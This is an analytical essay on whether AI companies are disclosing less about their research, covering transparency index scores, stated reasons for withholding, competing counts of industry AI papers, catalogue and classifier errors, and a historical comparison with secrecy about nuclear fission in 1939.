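GPT-4 nevertheless earned OpenAI 48 points in the 2023 transparency index, the second-highest score among the six companies assessed every year. The index also gives points for things other than technical detail, such as usage policies and terms of service, so a company can withhold almost everything about how it trained a model and still do relatively well. OpenAI's score later fell to 35, but the company had stopped describing its methods at least two years before that.

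The Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its internal review of research papers and introduced a six-month delay for those on generative AI that it considered strategically important. This is less drastic than a ban, but six months is a long time in this field, and a rival may have found the same technique by then.

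Google was also slow to document its products in 2025. The model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 came out well after the model, and Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitment to release them. Late documents make it harder to compile a consistent series, because an observer who checks on the day a model is released will record less disclosure than one who checks three months later.

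In September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). As in the GPT-2 decision, the company limited who could use the model and gave safety as the reason. Restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to study a model, but the developer isn't necessarily disclosing less about how it built the model.

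The other development concerns reports by outside organisations, which companies sometimes allow to test their models. These reports can contain facts that the developer left out of its own. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. If companies obtain that control, these evaluations will be a less independent source of evidence about disclosure.

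### Why companies withhold details

Competition is the reason companies give most plainly for withholding information. Anthropic said it withheld information for 27 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

Google also gave more specific reasons for withholding information. It said that describing its training data could help attackers carry out data poisoning, in which they plant misleading material where a developer is likely to collect it, and that stating the cost of a model would expose confidential business information. It said it did not report environmental effects because the industry has no standard way to measure them. It also argued that disclosing the amount of computing power could reveal its approach when combined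 with the number of parameters and a description of the architecture and data.

The argument about computing power has some force, because these quantities are linked. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can therefore estimate the third. AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ operations and 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024. If both figures describe the same training run, the model had roughly

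6 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 83 billion parameters

A competitor could learn from this how a company balances model size against the amount of data. Energy use would reveal some of the same information, because it depends closely on the amount of computation.

This supports the competitive reason better than the safety one. It is less clear how an attacker would benefit from knowing the number of operations, although Google says such details could help with reverse engineering. Safety is a more plausible reason for withholding the weights of a dangerous model or the exact sources of training data. Companies can often say something useful even about security without increasing the risk. For example, Anthropic and Google both earned the point for describing how they protect their models from theft.

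Companies may also have motives they do not mention. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason to say as little as possible about training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. This motive cannot be distinguished from the others in the publication record, because a company that fears a lawsuit will omit the same details as one protecting a valuable way of filtering data.

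Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company values it, since IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. But IBM has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer does. IBM estimates that it built its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model for about $10 million. Disclosure also helps it sell to businesses that want assurances about training data before they buy. A company that has spent far more to gain a few months' lead over its rivals would give up much more by publishing the same details.

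## Whether companies publish fewer papers, and whether papers are the right thing to count

Companies can also reveal less by publishing fewer papers. For about a decade, large technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, leading AI firms began asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

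If many companies did this, papers by company researchers should have become rarer. Several teams have counted such papers, and their estimates range from one in a thousand AI papers to more than one in three, mostly because they counted different things.

### Start-ups that rarely publish papers

The lowest estimate comes from a July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, and his colleagues. In 2015, Ioannidis pointed out that Theranos, a blood-testing start-up later exposed for fraud, had no peer-reviewed research behind its claims. He wanted to know whether AI start-ups followed a similar pattern. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes the method and results.

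The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. It counted a paper only if a company researcher was the first author or the corresponding author, the person who answers questions about the paper. These positions usually go to people who played a large part in the work.

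The search found 2,077 papers, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. Together, the companies produced about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had five or more qualifying papers.

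These figures show how little AI start-ups publish, but not whether they publish less than they used to or how much research they withheld. Many AI start-ups sell products built on other companies' models, and some may have done no research that would make a paper.

The figure of eight OpenAI researchers is less dramatic than it sounds, because most employees of a large company are not researchers, and the 4,500 includes people who joined too recently to have written five papers. The authorship rule also limits how many people can qualify. If a paper has 20 authors, with one listed first and another as the corresponding author, it counts for only those two. Some technical reports list their authors alphabetically or name the company as the author, so the first name is weak evidence of who led the work.

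The sample leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are long-established public companies. By Stanford HAI's count, Google built the most notable models released since 2014, and Meta the second most. The study therefore can't establish whether the largest corporate laboratories now publish fewer papers.

### What the critics of the study said

Some researchers accepted the finding and said it was what they would expect. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, compared AI companies with drug companies. A drug company can publish a discovery and still use a patent to stop rivals from selling the result, whereas an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, gave the example of Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Google patented some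 aspects of the transformer, but Abdalla said nobody paid Google to use it.

If companies publish little because rivals can copy what they read, they have the strongest reason to withhold the techniques that work best. Other researchers waste some effort when dead ends go unpublished, but an unpublished improvement in training could give one company a lead that outsiders cannot explain.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, objected instead that the study counted the wrong documents. Peer review can take months or years, and start-ups work much faster, so many announce their research in blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with code or datasets. Ioannidis and colleagues did not track these. Ghosh argued that whether a result appears in a journal or a blog matters less than whether the company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the result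 and build on it.

Ghosh is right that a count of papers can miss disclosure. A start-up that posts its weights, training code and a clear description on its website has disclosed more than one that publishes a vague conference paper, but only the second adds to the count. But many technical reports disclose very little. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, left out the training method. A move from papers to company documents preserves openness only if the documents are as detailed as the papers they replace.

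Ioannidis worries that without a scientific record, nobody can judge whether a company's claims are true, verified and reproducible. Peer review provides a check that a company blog lacks, because the reviewers do not work for the company and can demand more evidence before a paper appears. But the study did not separate reviewed claims from unreviewed ones, since a third of its papers were preprints that had not passed peer review. A technical report could count if it was posted on a preprint server, but not if it appeared only on the company's website.

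Ghosh and Ioannidis could both accept a document that describes the method fully, includes code, and has been peer reviewed. They disagree about which of these features matters most when a company offers only some of them. The description and the code matter more than the review for detecting withheld methods, because reviewers can reject a paper that hides its method but have no influence over a company that never submits a paper.

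Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that AI research could speed up the development of models with serious social and safety problems whether companies published it or kept it secret. On this view, publishing more is not necessarily good, though outsiders would still need to know whether companies were doing so.

### From papers to other documents

Companies now often publish important research outside conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, give the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples. They suggest that companies are turning to cheaper, faster channels, and that the pandemic hastened the change by making preprints more common. They add that large companies may no longer need conferences to attract attention.

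Counting these other documents is harder than counting papers. A conference publishes a fixed list of papers once a year, but no comparable list exists for company blogs. A blog post may describe a training technique in full or just announce a new office. A company may also describe a single study in a preprint, a conference paper and a blog post, so adding all three together would count the same research three times.

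A company's paper count can also rise sharply for reasons unrelated to disclosure. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 700 AI-generated mathematics papers (IBTimes UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026), about a third as many as Ioannidis and colleagues found for all 317 start-ups over their entire histories. A proof can be complete and correct without explaining how OpenAI trained the model that found it. An analyst who did not separate papers by subject might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had become one of the most open companies in AI.

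### Why estimates of the industry share differ

Four other measurements cover companies of every size, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

- Gnewuch and Ruas searched 49,811 papers from ten conferences for acknowledgements of company funding.
- Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, looked for papers written jointly by university and company researchers at two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI.
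- Stanford HAI classified AI publications in OpenAlex by the type of institution their authors came from.
- Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to classify the authors' employers on preprints in arXiv's AI category.

| Source | What makes a paper count as industry | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis and colleagues, as reported by 许 | An AI unicorn's researcher is first or corresponding author | About 0.1% in 2025 |
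| Gnewuch and Ruas | The authors acknowledge funding from a company | Under 2% in 2015, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | At least one author from a company and one from a university | 9% over 2010–2023, with a peak around 2020–21 |
| Stanford HAI | The authors' institutions are companies | 11.5% in 2024 |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | At least one author works for a company | 26.0% in 2021, 22.4% in 2025 |

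The 0.1% and 11.5% figures differ mainly because they cover different companies. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. If the 2025 total was similar, 0.1% would be about 260 papers, fewer than one per unicorn. Corporate AI research as a whole is around a hundred times larger, because most of it comes from companies that are not AI start-ups.

#### Funding and employment

Counting papers by industry funding gives a different set than counting them by their authors' employers. A paper that a Google employee writes as part of the job may have no outside grant to acknowledge, so it does not count as industry-funded. A university team's paper does count if it thanks Google for a grant, even if nobody at Google worked on it. Authors also sometimes forget to name their funders, so Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound.

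The decline from 11% to 9% in Gnewuch and Ruas's data could mean that companies moved their research elsewhere or that they gave less money to universities. Gnewuch and Ruas mention cost-cutting as a possible cause. Their data exclude NeurIPS, which was not in the database they used. The data also end in 2022, so they can't show what happened after ChatGPT made the field more competitive.

#### Any author and lead author

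Most joint papers have an academic in the lead, Yamauchi and Katsurai found. The industry share therefore depends heavily on whether a paper needs a company author or a company leader. Maganur and Kejriwal identified 2,594 company-only papers in 2025 and 7,441 joint ones, out of 44,832. Suppose that academics led two-thirds of the joint papers. Then the same year gives three quite different answers:

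- any company author: (2,594 + 7,441) ÷ 44,832 = 22.4%
- company lead author: (2,594 + 2,480) ÷ 44,832 = 11.3%
- company authors only: 2,594 ÷ 44,832 = 5.8%

Larger teams also push up the first figure. The average preprint in this category had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. If every author had an independent 8% chance of working for a company, the share of papers with at least one company author would be

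1 − 0.92^4.4 = 31% in 2021, and 1 − 0.92^5.5 = 37% in 2025,

although the companies' share of authors had not changed. The true effect is smaller, because people mostly write with colleagues from their own sector. Maganur and Kejriwal found that joint papers were only about a quarter to a third as common as they would be if authors teamed up at random. Still, a steady share of papers with a company author could hide a fall in the companies' share of authors.

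#### Where the papers appeared

Conferences, preprint servers and journals attract different kinds of research. Stanford HAI's total includes a large number of journal articles, while the arXiv figures cover only preprints. Companies may prefer arXiv, which would make their share higher there. Stanford HAI's percentages for universities, governments, companies and other sectors also add up to 100%, so a joint paper cannot count in full for both a university and a company. The first arXiv figure above does count joint papers in full for both.

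Industry's share of publications also varies by country. Stanford HAI reports 24.6% in the United States and 18% in China, both well above the world figure. If publishing grows fastest in countries with few AI companies, the worldwide industry share will fall even if American and Chinese companies publish as much as before.

#### Papers with no known employer

The biggest problem with the arXiv trend is missing information about authors' employers. Maganur and Kejriwal could not classify 32% of the preprints from 2021 or 37% of those from 2025. They read a random sample of 50 unclassified papers from each year to estimate how many of the rest had company authors. The apparent trend depends on how an analyst treats the unclassified papers.

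| Treatment of papers with no known employer | Share with a company author, 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as having none | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| Leave them out | 38.3% | 35.4% |
| Estimate their authors from the samples | 35.7% | 36.3% |

The industry share falls under the first two treatments and is flat under the third. The third is the most sensible because it uses evidence about the missing papers. In the samples of missing papers, 38% had a company author in 2025, up from 30% in 2021, so excluding them omits more company papers in 2025 than in 2021. But 50 papers is a small sample, and after allowing for sampling error in both years, the true change in industry share could range from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about seven.

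Part of the decline in the first row comes from incomplete data for December 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal identified only 12 joint papers among more than 3,000 that month. If joint papers had been as common as in the rest of the year, there would have been about 530. Using that number instead of 12 raises the 2025 figure from 22.4% to 23.6%, which removes about a third of the decline.

The evidence of a decline is better for conferences. Yamauchi and Katsurai took authors' employers directly from the papers and spent about 35 hours checking institutions for which their automatic methods gave conflicting results. The share of joint papers was flat until 2017, rose until around 2020 or 2021, and then fell. Coakley and colleagues found a similar peak in the overall company share at five conferences. Two of those five are AAAI and IJCAI, so the two studies partly cover the same papers. Together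 they suggest that companies have become less prominent at these conferences, while the arXiv data do not show a similar decline among preprints. This is roughly what we would expect if companies had moved some of their work out of conferences, as Ghosh and Gnewuch and Ruas suggest.

#### The most-cited papers

Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, Stanford HAI credits industry with 17 from 2021, 19 from 2022 and only six from 2024. The six must exclude at least some papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, and Microsoft to five. Some of the fall could therefore come from companies collaborating more, rather than no longer publishing their best work. The 2024 list may also change as papers gain citations.

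Gnewuch and Ruas found the opposite trend in citations for an earlier period. By 2021, researchers were citing industry-funded papers disproportionately often, although the industry-funded share of papers had begun to fall. So industry-funded research did not lose influence as its share of papers shrank between 2020 and 2022.

### How a share can fall while the count rises

The arXiv data also show why a falling share is weak evidence of withdrawal. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of preprints with an identified company author rose from 3,257 to 10,035, which is 3.08 times as many. The total number of preprints rose from 12,519 to 44,832, or 3.58 times as many. The new share is the old one multiplied by the ratio of these growth rates:

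26.0% × (3.08 ÷ 3.58) = 22.4%

Companies published about 6,800 more papers a year at the end of the period than at the start, but their share fell because everyone else's output grew faster. The total grew by 36% in 2025, so a company that published 20% more preprints that year than the year before would have had a smaller share.

Confusing the number of company papers with their share of all papers can reverse a conclusion. The MIT Sloan School of Management states that the number of published papers with industry co-authors has nearly doubled since 2000. But AI publishing as a whole more than doubled between 2013 and 2024, so if company papers had only doubled since 2000, their share would have fallen steeply. The figure more likely describes a share. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of industry-funded papers rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, which fits a growing industry presence.

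A share, like a count, does not show what fraction of its research a company publishes. The next table gives two four-year histories of an imaginary company that would look identical from outside.

| | At the start | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| All papers in the field | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Company's papers | 100 | 150 |
| Company's share of the field | 1.0% | 0.43% |
| **If the company became more open** | | |
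| Results produced | 200 | 250 |
| Fraction published | 50% | 60% |
| **If the company became more secretive** | | |
| Results produced | 200 | 500 |
| Fraction published | 50% | 30% |

A reader could conclude from the count that the company had become more open, or from the share that it had become less open, and either conclusion could be right. In the second history, the company publishes 50 more papers a year than before, but the number of results it withholds rises from 100 to 350.

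The second history is plausible for frontier developers, which have grown very quickly. Their paper counts could rise for years while they published a shrinking fraction of their work. Their share of all papers would eventually fall too, but it would also fall if universities used AI tools to write more papers.

### Counts that could settle the dispute

The disagreement between Ioannidis and Ghosh is partly factual, and better counts could resolve that part. The counts should follow individual companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the main Chinese developers, starting before the conference peak of 2018 to 2021 and continuing to the present. An industry-wide average is of little use because it mixes frontier developers with thousands of companies that do no comparable research.

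For each company and year, an analyst would need separate totals for

- conference and journal papers, with employee-led papers distinguished from those with any employee as an author
- preprints that did not later appear at a conference or in a journal
- technical reports and system cards
- blog posts that contain a method or result not published elsewhere
- releases of code, data and weights.

The analyst should count each study once, however many documents describe it, and sort the studies by subject. Papers on how to train a model reveal much more about a company's methods than papers that test a finished model or use it to prove theorems. If a company published fewer papers on training but more on mathematics, its total could stay the same while it disclosed much less of what a competitor would want to know.

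*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared leading companies by publications, citations, size of training runs and contributions to algorithmic innovations. It found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the innovations behind large language models, while Tencent and Baidu had less impact by many of the measures. The comparison includes the big companies that Ioannidis and colleagues left out, and its count of innovations is more relevant to whether companies withhold methods than a count of papers is. But it dates from 2023, so it can't show how publishing changed as competition increased.

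An analyst would also need to divide the totals by the number of research staff. Three patterns would then support different explanations:

| Papers on training methods, per researcher | Other documents with similar detail, per researcher | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Rising by a similar amount | The company moved its research out of papers |
| Falling | Flat or falling | The company publishes less of its research, or its staff do less research that could be published |
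| Steady | Steady | The company's falling share comes from growth elsewhere in the field |

Ghosh's argument predicts the first pattern, and the instructions to employees that Semafor reported would produce the second. The phrase "similar detail" is essential because an analyst who counted every blog post and system card as a replacement for a paper could wrongly conclude that a company had moved its research to those formats, when it had replaced descriptions of its methods with product announcements.

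## Whether the records are accurate enough to show a trend

To follow individual companies over time, an analyst needs a catalogue that credits papers to the right employer with the same accuracy every year. A constant error does less harm than a changing one. If a catalogue misses a third of a company's papers every year, the count is too low but its growth rate is right. If it misses a tenth one year and a third the next, a company with steady output seems to have cut it by about a quarter.

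### Missing employers

The share of AI publications with no known country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes mainly to changes in what the OpenAlex catalogue recorded. That year, the American share of publications fell three percentage points to 7.3%, although the American share of citations barely changed.

Missing country data could account for the whole fall in the American share. Among 2024 publications with a known country, the American share was 7.3 ÷ 60.7 = 12%. Suppose it was also 12% in 2023, and that 14% of publications had no known country that year. The American share of all publications in 2023 would then have been 12% × 86% = 10.3%, three points above the 2024 figure of 7.3%.

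Stanford HAI's figure of 11.5% for industry's share in 2024 has a related weakness, because it leaves out publications whose authors' employers are unknown. If those make up about 39% of the total, the true share depends heavily on who wrote them. It would be about 9% if companies wrote 5% of them, and about 15% if companies wrote 20%.

The gaps also vary by publisher. Jahn found that 94% of the articles published in 2023 by Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, had a recorded institution in the older version of OpenAlex, but only 6.3% of its 2025 articles had one in the rebuilt version. For Wiley, another large publisher, the number of articles with a recorded institution was about the same in both versions. A company whose researchers favoured Elsevier journals could therefore seem to stop publishing, while a rival whose researchers favoured Wiley journals would not.

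This problem affects fewer AI papers than Stanford HAI's text suggests. The text puts journals' share of AI publications in 2024 at 62.8%, but the chart shows about 124,000 journal articles out of 258,000 publications, or 48%.

### Why companies are harder to count than universities

OpenAlex uses software to match the affiliations authors write, such as "Univ of British Columbia", to a register of institutions. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*, published in July 2026, reports that for most academic institutions more than 98% of the matches are right, and the software finds more than 90% of those it should. Companies are harder to match because many have published little and have short names made of common words. For example, the software credited a company called Optical Sciences with work from the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona.

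Cottier and colleagues tested how well OpenAlex identified papers from AI companies. They compared the papers it attributed to a company with those that had the company's name in the text listing the authors' employers.

| Company | Credited by OpenAlex | Named in the employer text | Credited as a share of named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 81 | 236 | 34% |
| DeepMind | 801 | 1,182 | 68% |

If OpenAlex corrected its labels for OpenAI, the company's paper count could almost triple without any new papers, so a correction can distort a series of counts as badly as an error can.

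Even a text search misses some papers. The employer data for OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a well-known language model, left out the company. Cottier and colleagues therefore looked up the titles on OpenAI's own research page and added 82 papers. This raised the company's total citations from about 13,000 to 20,000 but cut its yearly citations per author from 163 to 96, because the new papers added many authors to the count.

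OpenAlex also credits companies with papers they did not produce. It credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of a famous 2012 image-recognition paper because one of its authors had since joined the company. Borrego and Urbano (2025) describe a record that mixed an author's employer with institutions from the funding section. Errors like this could give a company credit for university research it only funded.

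Company names and structures also change. Hook (2026), in *Market Dynamics, Governance and Open Research Metadata in the AI Era*, points out that unmaintained catalogues become less accurate as organisations merge or dissolve. (Hook works for Digital Science, which sells research data.) DeepMind merged with another Google laboratory in 2023, so an analyst has to decide whether to count the two together in earlier years. Analysts also differ in how they treat subsidiaries. Cottier and colleagues combined all of Microsoft's branches, while Yamauchi and Katsurai listed Microsoft Research Asia separately. Either choice can work, but only if the analyst applies it to every year.

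### Why recent years look thin

Researchers often post a paper on arXiv months before a conference or journal publishes it, and a catalogue may take even longer to record where it was published. Stanford HAI reports that conferences carried 36.6% of AI publications in 2013 and 23.8% in 2024, but warns that this delay may affect the latest figure. Its chart shows about 62,000 conference papers for 2024 and about as many in repositories such as arXiv. If catalogues later reclassify a fifth of the repository papers as conference papers, the conference share for 2024 will rise to about 29%.

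The two versions of a paper can also appear as separate records. Cottier and colleagues found that 14% of the works in their initial list were duplicates, so a catalogue that gets better at merging duplicates will show fewer papers.

Citation counts have a similar delay, because older papers have had longer to be cited. Cottier and colleagues allowed for this by counting only citations from the year of publication and the next three years. But their data ended in June 2023, so papers from 2020 onwards were counted over a shorter period. A fair comparison would count citations over the same length of time after publication for every paper.

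### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

When a language model decides whether each paper shares its code, its mistakes change both the level and the slope of the trend. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity, s, is the share of papers with code that it correctly identifies, and specificity, c, is the share of papers without code that it correctly rejects. If the true share of papers with code is p, the observed share is

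observed = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

The first part counts papers that the model correctly identifies, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (observed + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to yes-or-no judgements by language models. If s and c are both 0.9, observed shares of 13% and 69% become

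- (0.13 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = about 4%
- (0.69 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = about 74%

The true rise would then be 70 points instead of 56. When error rates are the same in two groups, they always shrink the measured difference between the groups to s + c − 1 times its true size, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for a similar problem in drug research.

The results of Coakley and colleagues provide measured error rates. In their random sample of 160 papers from the whole period, the model found 72 of the 74 papers with open code and wrongly credited 9 of the other 86 with it. Over five runs on the 400 papers from 2013 to 2016, it found an average of 25.2 of the 29 papers with code and wrongly credited an average of 7.4 of the other 371. In the early papers, it was more likely to miss code and less likely to credit it wrongly.

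| Source of error rates | s | c | Corrected 2014 | Corrected 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.900 | 0.900 | 4% | 74% |
| 160 papers, whole period | 0.973 | 0.895 | 3% | 67% |
| 400 papers, 2013–2016 | 0.869 | 0.980 | 13% | 79% |

The most sensible estimate uses the early error rates for 2014 and the whole-period rates for 2024. It shows code sharing rising from 13% to 67%, almost the same as the published rise from 13% to 69%. The early error rates may be too low, because Coakley and colleagues measured them on the same 400 papers they used to refine their questions. But code sharing rose greatly under every set of rates.

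Smaller changes are less certain. Suppose a classifier has the early error rates for two years, but in the third year its rates are close to those for the whole period (s = 0.97, c = 0.90) because papers are written differently.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share, no change | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Observed share | 44.5% | 44.5% | 53.5% |
| True share, steady growth | 40% | 50% | 60% |
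| Observed share | 36.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |

In the first case, the classifier produces a nine-point rise when nothing has changed. In the second, steady growth appears to double in pace in the third year, and an analyst might attribute the change to a new conference rule. A nine-point error matters little when the rise is more than 50 points, but it is larger than the six-point fall in training code that Hicsonmez and colleagues reported for 2025.

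The correction becomes unstable when s + c is close to 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If both are 0.55, for instance, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of ten percentage points in the result. The formula can also give a negative share when the observed share is lower than the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a language model's comparisons of peer reviews, set such results to zero.

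Small validation samples add more uncertainty. Nine false alarms among 86 papers are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 6% to 19%. The corrected share for 2024 changes little across that range, staying between 64% and 69%. But the observed share for 2014 was 13%, so a false-alarm rate of 19% would put the corrected share below zero.

### How AI-written papers change the total

AI tools are part of the reason monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026. If most of the extra papers are by researchers who don't work at companies, companies' share of papers falls even when companies publish as many papers as before.

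Invented references give some idea of how far careless use of AI has spread. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv and in three other collections. Some references fail to match a known work because of formatting problems or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. They estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

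Before 2023, researchers whose papers contained such references had published far less than comparable authors. By 2025 they had caught up, and on arXiv their output had grown 1.93-fold relative to the comparison group. About a third of those on arXiv had no earlier publications. These newcomers may also add to the missing employer data, because Stanford HAI lists a short publication record as one reason OpenAlex cannot identify an author's employer.

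Removing obviously fake papers would not restore the old total. The share of arXiv papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, because most invented references were scattered through papers whose other references were real. Counting only peer-reviewed papers would not remove the invented references either. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

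An analyst could instead calculate companies' share of papers only among organisations that were already publishing AI papers before 2023. This would exclude many newcomers, but it would not correct for established researchers who use AI to write more papers.

### What happens when a data source closes

OpenAlex inherited much of its content from Microsoft Academic Graph, an older catalogue that stopped adding new entries in 2021. Cottier and colleagues found that, as a result, OpenAlex was missing publications from 2022 and, to a lesser extent, from 2021. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so an analyst who did not know about the closure might have taken the missing publications as a sign that companies were becoming more secretive as competition increased.

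The loss may not affect all kinds of publication equally. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) calls for a study of the content that OpenAlex got only from the Microsoft catalogue. Without such a study, it is hard to know which conferences or publishers are most likely to be missing from later years.

Old versions of a catalogue can disappear too. When OpenAlex launched its rebuilt version in November 2025, it offered a tool for comparing the old and new data. By 13 December it had taken the tool down, because it no longer updated the old version. Jahn and Haupka could still measure the break because they had access to a copy from September 2025.

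If two sources cover the same year, an analyst can use that year to join their series. If the old source finds 800 company papers and the new one finds 1,000, the analyst can multiply the earlier values by 1.25, assuming that the old source missed the same fraction of papers every year. Without an overlap, nobody can tell whether the count rose from 800 to 1,000 because companies published more papers or because the new source found more of them.

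### How to check whether a trend is real

An analyst can check a trend by following a fixed panel, meaning the same organisations every year. In the transparency index, the fall between 2024 and 2025 was 17 points overall but six among companies in both editions. For publications, the analyst also needs a fixed list of each company's names and subsidiaries, and should compare the results with the company's own research page. A panel becomes outdated as new companies grow. Cottier and colleagues had to leave Anthropic out of their publication figures because it was too new. A second panel for newcomers would solve this without changing the first.

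Hand-checked samples from every year can show whether a classifier's accuracy has changed. Coakley and colleagues checked a random sample of 160 papers, or about 15 a year, which is too few to measure accuracy in any one year. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 10% to within five points, with 95% confidence, a researcher would need to check about 138 papers without code for each year. These papers should be drawn at random from those in the study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a correction based on error rates from a sample chosen for convenience can be wrong, because difficult cases may be more common in the rest of the data.

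It also helps to run the same query on two databases. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) examined cases where Scopus, a subscription database, credited a paper to an institution and OpenAlex did not. In 23% of these cases, OpenAlex had no text naming any author's employer. Scopus also made mistakes, so when the two disagree, someone needs to read the paper. Even when two databases agree, both may be missing the same information if they rely on what publishers send them.

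Comparing databases can also show which companies a catalogue may undercount most. Cottier and colleagues found that citation counts in Semantic Scholar, another research catalogue, were on average 1.9 times as high as in OpenAlex. The ratio was 1.6 for IBM, 3.6 for DeepMind and 4.2 for OpenAI. They could not tell which catalogue was more accurate, but anyone using OpenAlex alone might have greatly underestimated the influence of DeepMind and OpenAI.

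## Whether silence can be detected: nuclear fission from 1939 to 1945

Correcting for missing employers and classifier errors only helps with published papers. If researchers withhold a method, an outsider can at most notice that expected papers have not appeared. In the best-known example, American physicists largely stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov later noticed the gap and concluded that the Americans were working in secret.

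Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. In December 1938, scientists discovered that a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough neutrons to cause at least one more split, a chain reaction follows. A reactor controls this reaction, while a bomb lets it grow explosively.

### Szilard's failed attempt in 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct his attempts to keep the subject secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found secrecy alien to science.

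After the discovery of fission, Szilard raised the matter with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that fission might release neutrons and make bombs possible. He added that he might later send a cable about withholding results. No cable came in the following weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

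The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

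Szilard and his friends proposed a plan to the French on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* knew about it.

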